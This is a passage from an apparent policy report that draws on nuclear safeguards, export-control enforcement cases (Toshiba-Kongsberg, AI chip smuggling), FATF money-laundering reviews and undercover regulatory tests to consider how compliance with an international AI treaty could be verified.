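The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds to the Security Council. The Board avoided this requirement in South Korea's case because its conclusion did not find non-compliance. South Korea's failures to report nevertheless fit the current glossary's definition of non-compliance, which is a state's violation of its safeguards obligations.

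Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) accuses the IAEA of giving South Korea "a free pass". The article describes a diplomatic campaign by South Korean officials to have the director general leave the enrichment out of his report. Any such campaign failed, since the report describes the enrichment in detail. The Board's leniency can be defended as a reward for coming forward, because a government that expects a referral has less reason to report what it finds in its own laboratories. This defence is stronger for the laser experiments than for the plutonium work, which South Korea admitted only after the IAEA had physical evidence.

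The IAEA's statute ties the decision that a state is in breach to the decision about how to respond. An AI treaty could separate them, so that its governing body could plainly record a breach but respond mildly if the violation was small and the state had disclosed it itself.

### Inspectors from the region

Some countries place another inspectorate between the national authorities and the IAEA. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has its own accounting rules, sanctions and inspectors, who work for the Community rather than the government whose plants they visit. Under *The Text of the Agreement* (1973), which seven European states and Euratom concluded with the IAEA, Euratom does much of the work that a national system does elsewhere.

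The IAEA relies on Euratom on nearly the same terms as on a state. It takes "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is and avoids unnecessary duplication, but it must verify Euratom's findings with its own measurements. In practice the two bodies duplicated a good deal of work, and in 1992 they agreed on a New Partnership Approach. They now plan inspections together, share instruments and often assign one person to a task that two people used to do, with quality checks so that each body can still reach its own conclusion. The IAEA insists that the arrangement saves money and that it does not delegate essential inspection work.

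Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, so the inspectors have a motive to look carefully. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA have a joint safeguards agreement, with a protocol on coordinating inspections.

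The IAEA also adjusts its plans to the technical ability of the national or regional authority. According to the glossary, it considers, for example, whether the authority runs its own inspections or audits and whether measurements at plants that handle loose material meet international standards.

A regional inspectorate is most useful when a company has captured its national regulator, because the company would also have to influence the regional inspectors. It helps less with undeclared laboratories, and not at all if every government in the region wants to protect the same company. For AI, a group of countries could pool their few qualified inspectors in a regional inspectorate, but the treaty's other parties would need to repeat some of its tests before relying on the results.

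### Counting chips, and what they compute

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers how 24 of the IAEA's tools might apply to AI. One is the itemised list of nuclear material that each facility must submit. The AI version would be a confidential inventory of a data centre's hardware, including its chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates this as hard to carry out now because it needs an international body with the power to demand the lists. The objection is mainly about timing, since a treaty could create that body.

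Chips would suit the material balance better than plutonium powder does, because they are separate items that can be counted. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 4,000 and sells or scraps 1,500, it should have 12,500 left. If inspectors count 12,380, the operator has to explain 120 missing chips and cannot blame measurement error. The South Korean bundle suggests that a dishonest operator would hide them among the scrapped chips, so inspectors could require the operator to keep broken chips until someone had checked their serial numbers.

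Even a perfect count of chips establishes only capacity, and inspectors could not use the same method to account for the work the chips do. Uranium that enters a plant must leave it, stay there or change in a reactor by an amount the operator can calculate, but computation has no such balance. For a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors could calculate the chip-hours available in a year and subtract those used by declared jobs, but the company would supply the figures for both the jobs and the idle time. If inspectors could check the site's overall usage only to within five percentage points, the company could hide work equivalent to 500 chips running all year. Even an exact total would not show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. Inspectors could not keep a reliable inventory of the models either, because a company can copy one without removing anything from the original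 machine.

Computation also leaves no trace like the particles in Seoul, which were still there 15 years after the scientists dissolved the fuel. Inspectors would therefore depend on tamper-proof records made while the computation was running. Proposals for technical monitoring of compute aim to provide such records.

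## Export-control enforcement, from machine tools to AI chips

Governments already use export controls to try to limit where advanced chips go. Under these controls, a company needs its government's permission to sell certain goods abroad. Allies agree on what to withhold and rely on one another to police their own exporters, so export controls have the same two-level problem as an AI treaty. During the Cold War, Japan and most Western governments worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which listed the technology that its members would not sell to communist countries. COCOM had no treaty behind it and could not punish a member that ignored its lists, as Wrubel explains in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989).

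### Nine axes declared as two

In April 1981, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company in which Toshiba held just over half the shares, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines for milling ships' propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned arms maker in Norway, supplied the computers to control them. The machines could cut along nine axes at once, but COCOM barred the sale of any with more than two. Both companies told their governments that the equipment had two axes and would go to a civilian site in Leningrad.

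Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) certified that August that the sale needed no export approval. The application named a model that was missing from Toshiba Machine's sales brochures, but MITI's staff had little time to notice. A 1987 magazine article in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Trade* file puts their workload at 200,000 applications a year. MITI had about 40 people on this work in early 1987, and if it had as many in 1981, each handled about 20 applications per working day. Customs officers then approved the shipping papers without looking inside the crates. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a Norwegian study of the affair, points out that no country's customs service was equipped to inspect such goods physically, so officials mostly checked the companies' own paperwork.

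In December 1985, Hitori Kumagai, who had just left the trading firm that first arranged the deal, sent COCOM's chairman a detailed account of it. MITI interviewed the people involved ten times. In March 1986 it reported "no clear grounds for suspecting illegal exports", according to parliamentary records cited in Hamamoto's *Japan Export Control Violation Cases* (2026). Toshiba Machine's engineers had demonstrated only the machines' simple functions during working hours and shown Soviet visitors the rest when the plant was empty, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. During the cover-up, employees burned documents in the factory furnaces.

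The United States had its own intelligence and raised the matter with Tokyo twice in 1986. Japan rejected the second complaint using information that Toshiba had supplied, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA officer. In January 1987 the Americans took their evidence to a COCOM meeting in Paris. Japan issued another denial in March, but the story was reaching the American press, and MITI began a full investigation at the end of the month. The company soon admitted that the machines had nine axes. On 30 April the police searched its offices and seized almost all its files.

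Kumagai's letter and the American intelligence both came from outside the company and the ministry. Accounts still differ over which first exposed the sale, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). But MITI had known of Kumagai's claims for about a year without changing its answer, because it tested them by questioning the people he accused. The machines were in Leningrad by then, so the best evidence left in Japan was in the company's files. MITI gained no new legal powers before the company confessed, but foreign pressure had given the government a reason to use its existing ones.

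The failed inquiry also protected the company in court. Japanese prosecutors had three years to bring charges, and the four machines had left Japan between December 1982 and June 1983. When MITI reported that it had found nothing, prosecutors could still have brought charges over any machine shipped after March 1983. A year later, the deadline had passed for all four. The Tokyo District Court (1988) case therefore concerned later exports of cutter heads and software. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that the company and two of its executives were found guilty.

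### Overworked or captured?

MITI's workload explains why it missed the false application, but doesn't explain the ten fruitless interviews well. The ministry's main job was to promote Japanese trade. Wrubel describes how it had earlier let a company sell the Soviet Union a huge floating dock, although Japan's Defence Agency had warned that the dock could have military uses. Wrubel also cites Japanese press reports that a MITI official had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get around COCOM's rules. If those reports were right, the ministry was partly captured by the industry it regulated, and more staff would not have solved that problem.

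Norway had a conflict of interest too, since the state owned Kongsberg, but its police investigated much more thoroughly. They found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Their report named suspected companies in France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. Of the five countries, only West Germany had cooperated with the inquiry, the newspaper reported in *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The police also found that officials at Norway's trade ministry had destroyed many of the key documents.

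Japan's reforms were substantial. A September 1987 law raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three. It also made attempted violations a crime and gave prosecutors five years to bring charges. MITI increased its export-control staff from 40 to 103 and pressed exporters to set up internal compliance programmes. About three years after the scandal, the Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied the reforms, counted nearly 2,200 of these programmes, of which MITI had approved almost 700.

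A new Japanese investigation team also went through old export records, and its first charges were against two trading firms that had sold electronic machinery to China, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Special Japanese team probes illegal technology transfers*. But the same newspaper's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported in March 1988 that MITI still decided for itself when to consult the Foreign Ministry about a sale, and that Japanese companies worried more about the American reaction than about security. The United States accounted for about 38% of Japan's trade and the Soviet Union for 1.3%, so a threat to the American market could change behaviour quickly, though it was less clear what would happen once the Americans lost interest.

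Exporters could still evade controls by misdescribing their goods. Between 2000 and 2008, the Hiroshima company Horkos exported around 650 machine tools without licences by labelling them as less capable models, according to King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer*. Despite stiffer penalties and a larger staff, officials still relied on the exporter's description of the goods.

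### What an X in the matrix means

In 2004, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to control exports of materials that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The controls must be "appropriate effective" ones, with penalties for violators. Each state decides for itself which practices are appropriate and effective (International Peace Institute, 2012), although the word "effective" seems to imply more than compliance on paper. The committee that oversees the resolution consists of the Security Council's 15 members, assisted by up to nine experts. It sets no specific standards and does not investigate violations.

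The committee keeps a matrix for each state, with a field for each part of the resolution. Its experts fill in the fields mainly from what the state has reported, ask the state to comment, and publish the matrix only if the state consents. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, a question mark means that the measures a state cited may be incomplete or irrelevant, and a blank means that the committee lacks information. An X means that the committee has found evidence of a relevant measure, but does not necessarily mean that the state has fully met the obligation. The committee says that the matrix is not a tool for measuring compliance.

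The resolution doesn't cover propeller mills, but a similar matrix for COCOM's rules would have made Japan's controls look better than they were in 1981. Japan had an export law, a licensing ministry, customs checks and criminal penalties, and each would probably have received an X, even though MITI certified the nine-axis machines that year.

By January 2023, 185 states had submitted a first report and 124 of them had added more information, according to the 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*. One reason for this high participation may be that reporting carries little risk. The committee carefully avoids assessing individual states, according to an article from the Arms Control Association. This caution is useful because governments that expect help will describe gaps in their laws that they might hide if they were being judged. An AI treaty could keep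 such a matrix for arranging assistance, but it would need a separate body, with its own evidence, to judge enforcement.

### Scoring countries from the outside

Researchers at the Institute for Science and International Security, a non-profit in Washington, make the judgments that the 1540 Committee avoids. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) scores the export controls of 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators, grouped under international commitment, legislation, the ability to monitor trade, the ability to stop the financing of weapons programmes, and enforcement. A country can earn up to 1,300 points, with financing and enforcement weighted most heavily.

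The average score was 579, or 45% of the maximum, and scores ranged from −188 to 1,083. Together, countries earned 63% of the available points for legislation but only 42% for enforcement. Governments may find it easier to pass laws than to apply them, which would explain the gap. Only 76 countries had export laws as comprehensive as the researchers wanted.

Scores had risen in every category since 2021, and the number of countries with at least 1,000 points had grown from six to 20. Yet the same volume describes large quantities of dual-use goods reaching Russia during its war in Ukraine, including from countries that opposed the invasion. Both findings can be true if controls improved but Russia's buyers got better at evading them even faster, or if the countries that improved were not on the smuggling routes. Some of the rise may also come from better information, because several governments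 sent the researchers extra material for this edition.

A total score can also mislead anyone trying to predict smuggling, because points for treaty membership can offset points lost for weak border controls, and a smuggler needs only one weak port. Albright and colleagues partly deal with this by ranking major suppliers and likely transit countries separately. They also say that high scores are hard to translate into effectiveness because smugglers keep adapting. Reviewers of money-laundering controls go further and rate the effectiveness of a country's controls separately from its laws.

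### Visiting the buyer

Index researchers cannot find out whether a particular machine is where its buyer promised to keep it, because someone has to go and look. COCOM's members relied mostly on documents, such as a certificate from the buyer's government that the goods had arrived and a statement from the buyer about their use. The US Commerce Department also carries out end-use checks, in which an officer visits the buyer. Before a licence is granted, the officer checks whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods, and after delivery, whether the goods are there.

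Suppose a Chinese factory has bought an American laser system. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, an American officer first sends a request to China's Ministry of Commerce. The ministry contacts the factory, arranges a date and sends its own officials along. The officer compares the laser's serial number with the export record, checks how the staff use it and asks what they make with it. The US Commerce Department can then clear the buyer, refuse future licences or restrict the company's purchases.

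The arrangement gives the host government a good deal of control. It knows about each visit in advance, and for years it could delay one with few consequences, since American exporters could often keep selling to the company in the meantime.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department set a timetable for its requests to check companies abroad. If the host government prevents a check for 60 days, the department starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which means exporters must do more paperwork and cannot use licence exemptions when selling to it. If the government prevents the check for another 60 days, the department starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters then need a licence to sell it goods that US rules cover, and the department often refuses.

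Delay now harms the company, so it has a reason to press its government to let the inspectors in. The department put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. By mid-December it had removed about two dozen Chinese companies after completing checks with the ministry's help, and had moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks. The timing suggests that the threat worked in China, although the two governments were also trying to improve relations that autumn. Russia had much less to lose, because the United States had already cut off most technology exports to it after it invaded Ukraine.

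The rule also avoids the public accusation that has helped to deter states from requesting challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because American officials only have to record that a deadline has passed. An AI treaty could set similar deadlines, perhaps with loss of access to chips as the penalty. Its drafters would have to decide whether to punish a company that would admit inspectors if its government allowed it. The penalty would weaken as a country learned to make its own chips.

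Even on a successful visit, the officer sees only the site that the buyer names, and the buyer can move the goods the next day. For AI chips, finding every server in place would not reveal who was using them, since a customer in another country can rent the computing power over the internet.

### Smuggled chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and by January 2023 it had parallel commitments from Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, according to Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security*. Smugglers soon began buying the chips through other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to infer the total from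 indirect evidence, such as reported deals.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips made by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had reached China in three months. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the trade. This method gives a firmer minimum than extrapolation, but it provides little evidence about deals that left no contract for journalists to find.

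Prosecutors have uncovered some large schemes. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case over the export and attempted export of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers had relabelled the goods with the name of a fake company. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the case involved about 5,000 chips, or 4% of the think tank's median estimate for 2024.

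In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The case was worth about $390 million. Singapore does not directly enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors used an ordinary fraud law. In July 2025, Malaysia, where some of the servers had gone, began requiring permits for exports and transfers of American AI chips.

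In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that the group had set out non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. If the allegation is true, inspectors who only counted the servers could have missed the diversion. Checking serial numbers would have been better, and switching on a random sample of the machines better still.

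Few people are available to carry out such visits. The think tank found that the Commerce Department had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. In 1987, according to Wrubel, Norway had six officials for export licensing, while the Commerce Department's licensing office alone had 488. Today's shortage is of staff to check what happened to the goods after they were licensed.

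The rules also have gaps. In September 2025 the Commerce Department applied its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, which would have made it harder for listed companies to buy through subsidiaries. It suspended the change that November, after trade talks with China. Hamamoto notes that the department has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### The chip inside Huawei's processor

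In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from the Chinese technology company Huawei and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC had already noticed that a chip it was making for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, matched the one in Huawei's processor. It stopped supplying Sophgo and told the authorities. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

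The discovery of one chip did not establish the size of the leak, since it could have been old stock or a stray. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, later reported, based on conversations with officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these chips. That is many times the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024, although Huawei's later Ascend 910C processor combined two of the chips and was still less powerful than Nvidia's best.

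As with Toshiba Machine, the paperwork had apparently been in order, and the error came to light through evidence that the people responsible did not control. TechInsights needed no permission from Huawei, China or Taiwan, because it could buy the product. Treaty inspectors could trace hardware the same way, but not the models trained on it, because a finished model does not show which chips trained it and its developer may never release it.

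### More arrests, or more crime?

The number of chip-smuggling cases grew in 2025, and the law firm Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* describes robust enforcement of US export controls that year. A rise in cases is as hard to interpret as a clean record, because authorities may be catching a larger share of smugglers or there may be more smugglers.

If smugglers send 1,000 shipments in a year, and the authorities detect 2% of them and prosecute half of those, there will be 10 prosecutions. If there are 20 the next year, the public can't tell from that number whether smuggling doubled to 2,000 shipments or the authorities detected 4% of another 1,000.

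Random audits can distinguish a strict regulator from a lax one, and they can also show whether a rise in cases comes from more smuggling or more policing. If an agency audits 200 randomly chosen chip buyers and finds 10 violations, and the next year audits 400 and finds 20, the number of cases has doubled but the violation rate is still 5%, so the extra cases came from extra policing. Black-market prices provide further evidence. If the premium for smuggled chips falls while arrests rise, and demand has not dropped, smuggling has probably become easier.

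Hamamoto reports that customs audits after shipment uncovered 59% of the violations that Japan's trade ministry settled in the year to March 2025, up from 43% the year before. The ministry does not publish the number of cases, so the share may have risen because customs officers found more violations or because companies reported fewer. Companies that had filed a compliance programme with the ministry found 61% of their violations themselves, while customs found 74% of the violations at companies without one.

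The ministry classed only 2% of the violations as intentional. Most exporters may well be honest, but audits of a company's books also detect mistakes more easily than deception. Toshiba Machine, for example, split the income from one illegal shipment between two accounting periods so that the jump in sales would not attract attention.

Changes in the law also affect the count of violations. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved customers in China, on the same day that the Justice Department announced the Texas case, which included that chip. Britain, by contrast, added chips for data centres to its control lists on 1 December 2026. Either change would alter the number of violations even if shipments stayed the same. Comparing countries is harder still, because Singapore's case would appear in its statistics as fraud.

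A country can also look worse because it investigated. Norway's police documented 140 illegal sales by a state-owned company, while the governments that ignored their requests had no such total. Penalising states for the number of violations they report would discourage investigations like Norway's. Treaty partners could learn more from individual cases, such as whether the regulator found the violation itself, how long it took, and whether the defendant was a small trader or a company that the government wanted to protect.

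A prosecution may also be a mistake. In 2020 Japanese police arrested three executives of Ohkawara Kakohki, a maker of industrial dryers, for allegedly exporting equipment that could help produce biological weapons. One of them fell ill in detention and died before prosecutors dropped the case in 2021. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the investigation had been unlawful. An assessment of enforcement based on arrests in 2020 would have counted the case in Japan's favour.

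## Money-laundering reviews and undercover tests

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international rules against money laundering, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Criminals launder money through banks, lawyers and firms that sell ready-made companies, so governments can keep this commitment only by making private businesses check their customers. Since 2013, FATF's reviewers have rated each country separately on its laws and on how well those laws work. FATF asks for evidence beyond the number of prosecutions, because that number is a poor measure of how well a government supervises its companies.

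### What assessors ask a regulator

The legal rating covers FATF's 40 recommendations, such as the rule that banks must identify their customers. Assessors rate the country on each one, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The effectiveness rating runs from "high" to "low" and covers 11 results that a good system should produce, which FATF calls immediate outcomes. FATF says the country must demonstrate that its system works. A regulator that did good work but kept no record of it would therefore get a poor rating.

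One of the outcomes is supervision. In the round of reviews that began in 2013, assessors judged it by asking six questions.

| What assessors ask | Evidence a regulator might offer |
|---|---|
| Do licensing checks keep criminals from owning or running firms? | Refused applications, unlicensed firms it found |
| Does the regulator know which firms are riskiest? | Risk ratings for sectors and firms |
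| Does it inspect risky firms more often and more closely? | Inspection plans and reports |
| Do its penalties deter firms from breaking the rules? | Fines, orders, withdrawn licences |
| Has its work made firms comply better? | Results of repeat inspections |
| Do firms understand their duties? | Guidance, training, interviews with firms |

Suppose a regulator reports that it inspected 300 firms last year, found 900 faults and fined four companies. Assessors would want to know whether the 300 included the riskiest firms, whether inspectors had found the same faults on their previous visit, and whether the fines were large enough to matter. The hardest question to answer is whether compliance has improved, because the regulator needs evidence about the firms as well as its own activity.

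The assessors are experts from other countries. They study the assessed country's documents, then visit for about two weeks to interview officials and companies. They can ask to meet companies without officials present. Their draft goes to FATF's plenary, where the member governments discuss it and decide by consensus. Some of these governments may be lenient because they will face reviews of their own. Others in FATF's network then review the report's quality and consistency before it is published. FATF (2026) adopted its reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 and scheduled their publication for the autumn to allow time for this review.

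### The grey list

FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its grey list, but it cannot fine one. A listed country commits to an action plan with deadlines. Monaco was listed in June 2024. Two years later FATF gave its reforms preliminary approval, but assessors still had to check them on site before Monaco could leave the list (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). On 30 October 2026, FATF removed Monaco and three other countries from the list and warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

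Much of the pressure comes from foreign banks, which may check a listed country's customers more closely or turn them away. After the October changes, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit told American institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF also keeps a separate black list of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. An AI treaty could seek similar pressure from chip makers and cloud companies.

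### Good laws, weak supervision

FATF (2022) reviewed its results for 120 countries and territories and reported that 76% had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations in law, up from 36% in 2012. Only 10% had effective systems of supervision, and none had earned the top rating for supervision by November 2021. Adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies existed in 52%, but only 9% were applying them effectively.

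The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. FATF updated the legal ratings when countries improved their laws, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original reviews. A country reviewed in 2015 could therefore get credit for a law it passed in 2019 but not for anything its regulator had achieved since the review. Newer ratings probably would not have closed a gap this large, though, because passing a law is much quicker than changing how thousands of firms behave.

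A new round began in 2024, but it has produced too few results for a similar comparison. The plenary adopted reports on Belgium and Malaysia in October 2025 (FATF 2025), on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026, and on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026. The rated outcomes have also changed. Assessors now judge regulators together with the firms they supervise, and rate the financial sector separately from professions such as law and accounting, so no single new figure will correspond to the 10%.

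FATF also reviewed the United States, based on a visit in March 2026. It gave the country the lowest effectiveness rating for transparency about who owns companies and placed it in "enhanced follow-up", according to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026). The United States had received the same rating in 2016. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Pycraft also describes a separate request that would let the government dispose of the ownership reports it had already received. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) also identifies the regulation of professionals outside finance as a weakness.

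FATF was evidently willing to give a founding member a poor rating, but after ten years the rating had not been enough to change that member's policy.

### Do assessors reward paperwork?

Critics doubt that even the effectiveness ratings measure results. The scholars Halliday, Levi and Reuter called the whole system a "Potemkin Village" in 2014. Assessors can count inspections, fines and prosecutions, but nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so a busy regulator can look like an effective one. Similarly, a bank can file thousands of reports on suspicious customers without stopping any of those customers.

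FATF's own leaders have made similar complaints about banks and regulators. Its executive secretary, David Lewis, said in 2019 that there was "a 100% failure rate" in the precautions it expects banks to take. In 2021 its president, Marcus Pleyer, said most regulators and compliance officers took "a basic tick-box approach". *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) cites both remarks as grounds for doubting that stricter rules have changed behaviour.

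FATF replies that its reviews have pushed governments to act and that the new round is more demanding. It planned to review countries more often, focus on their largest risks, and give each one a list of actions to complete within three years. These changes should make it harder for a country to satisfy assessors just by passing a new law. But the assessors still rely largely on evidence the country has gathered and on interviews everyone has prepared for. Reviews of AI supervision modeled on FATF's, which some researchers have proposed, would have the same problem.

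### Twenty-one imaginary consultants

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman covertly tested whether firms that sell shell companies followed FATF's rules. Shell companies have no real business of their own but can hold bank accounts and property. The rules require that the authorities can find out who really owns such a company. In practice this depends on the firms that sell them, because if these firms do not ask for a customer's identity documents, probably nobody else will.

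For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and, in nearly every version, which documents the customer would need to provide. The basic version came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. Other versions came from a consultant on government contracts in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, or from an adviser to Muslim charities who was based in Saudi Arabia but came from a country the researchers associated with terrorism. Some emails mentioned FATF's identity rule, with or without a warning about penalties, and some offered extra money for confidentiality.

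The researchers assigned the versions at random, so any large difference in the replies should come from the wording and not from the kind of firm. Two people independently classified every reply. A reply counted as full compliance if the firm asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document, and as partial compliance if it asked for something weaker.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. The remaining firms refused or asked for weaker documents. In an earlier exchange, one provider told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given". The table gives the results for the international sample as shares of all emails sent.

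| Version of the email | No reply | Asked for certified documents | Asked for no documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 15.2% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Mentions FATF's rule | 48.6% | 16.9% | 9.0% |
| Mentions rule and penalties | 49.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% |
| Offers extra payment | 49.9% | 14.2% | 6.0% |

FATF expects firms to examine risky customers more closely, but the customer from a corrupt country was as likely as the basic one to get an offer with no questions asked. Findley and colleagues also stress that fewer firms asked this customer for certified documents, but most of that drop came from firms that did not reply. About a third of the firms that replied asked for certified documents in each case. The terrorism emails had a clearer effect, partly because more firms ignored them.

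Mentioning the rule made little difference, which suggests that ignorance of it was not the main problem. The threat of penalties from FATF had no statistically significant effect on offers without documents. In a separate American sample, the share of such offers fell from 11.1% to 7.6% when the emails named the US tax authority instead. Firms may have taken more notice of an agency that could actually penalise them.

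The extra payment reduced the number of firms that asked for certified documents but did not increase offers of service without any documents. The experiment is therefore only moderate evidence that customers can bribe these firms to break the rules.

### Rich countries and tax havens

The researchers also calculated that, to get one offer with no identity check, a customer would have to approach an average of 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). No firm in the Cayman Islands, Jersey or the Bahamas made such an offer. In the American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% internationally. Only 10 of the 1,722 American firms met the full standard.

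Cost doesn't explain the results well, since poorer countries did better than rich ones. The United States did not license these firms at all, while many tax havens did after years of pressure from the OECD's members, which faced less pressure themselves. Outside pressure seems to have changed how firms in small countries behaved, so a FATF review may still have some use.

Most of the firms that never replied were probably not doing so to avoid suspicious customers. When the researchers wrote again to firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business, more than 90% ignored that email too.

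Another weakness is that the team never bought a company. A firm that asked for nothing in an email might still have asked for a passport before completing the sale. In 2012 an American radio journalist did set up two companies, one in Belize and one in Delaware. Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* reports that only the firm in Belize followed the identity rule. These purchases fit the pattern in the emails, though two are too few to prove much by themselves.

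Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. The share of emails that got an offer with no identity check rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two groups of firms differed, so this may not be a real decline, but it is hard to argue that a decade of new rules had improved compliance. Some of those rules created public registers of owners, but nobody verified the entries, and Britain's register included a Mr Jesus Christ with an address in Heaven.

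The team then compared its first results with a score for each country's laws in 2010. Firms in countries with stricter laws tended to comply better, but the laws accounted for about 17% of the variation in compliance. The United States did much worse in practice than its laws would suggest. Treaty partners who knew only a country's laws would often have misjudged its firms.

Banks did little better. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up shell companies and used them to ask banks around the world for accounts. The banks barely distinguished between risky and harmless customers, and the amount of money on offer made little difference. The researchers suggest that the banks were following routines. An AI regulator could follow a routine too, checking that every form was complete without asking whether the training run it described was plausible.

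### Buying radioactive material with a fax machine

Undercover testers can also approach the regulator itself. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) this way. The NRC and the states it authorises decide who may buy radioactive material for uses such as medicine and industry. Some of that material could be used in a "dirty bomb", which scatters it with ordinary explosives.

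In 2007, GAO investigators posed as businessmen from West Virginia. They had a post office box, a telephone and a fax machine, and they got a licence within 28 days, according to Bellona (2007). They then altered it so they could order more material than it allowed. PBS News Hour's *Sting Uncovers Gaps in Government Oversight of Dirty Bomb Components* (2007) reported that Maryland, which issues its own licences, had insisted on visiting the company.

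The NRC (2007) replied that the material posed little risk. But GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) reports that the NRC had suspended licensing on 1 June, before the findings became public, and issued stricter guidance 11 days later. The new guidance generally required new applicants to receive a visit or meet officials in person. An independent panel later noted that the investigators had known every step of the NRC's checks in advance from its public guidance, according to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008). The test was still fair, because a smuggler could have read the same guidance.

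GAO tested the checks again with three fictitious companies, for which it rented empty premises, and published the results in 2016. Officials who visited two of the sites asked enough questions to stop the applications. At the third, GAO's *Nuclear Security* reports, an official accepted the investigators' assurances, and the company got its licence. The new visits had helped, but only when officials asked enough questions. Three attempts are too few to estimate how often the checks work, since two successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%.

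From 2020, the investigators bypassed the licensing officials by setting up five shell companies, forging licences from images they found online, and ordering material directly from sellers. Two sellers accepted the forgeries, and a third attempt failed because someone recognised the licence as fake, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The investigators refused delivery, so they never held the material. The NRC learned of the operation only in March 2022.

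GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) recommended that sellers immediately start checking such licences with the regulator. In March 2024 the NRC's commissioners announced that they could not decide on the rule, and they had taken no further action by March 2026. The NRC had tightened its licensing within days in 2007, but this time it left a known weakness unfixed for years. Undercover tests therefore still need someone with authority over the regulator to make it act on the failures they expose.

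### A decoy for an AI regulator

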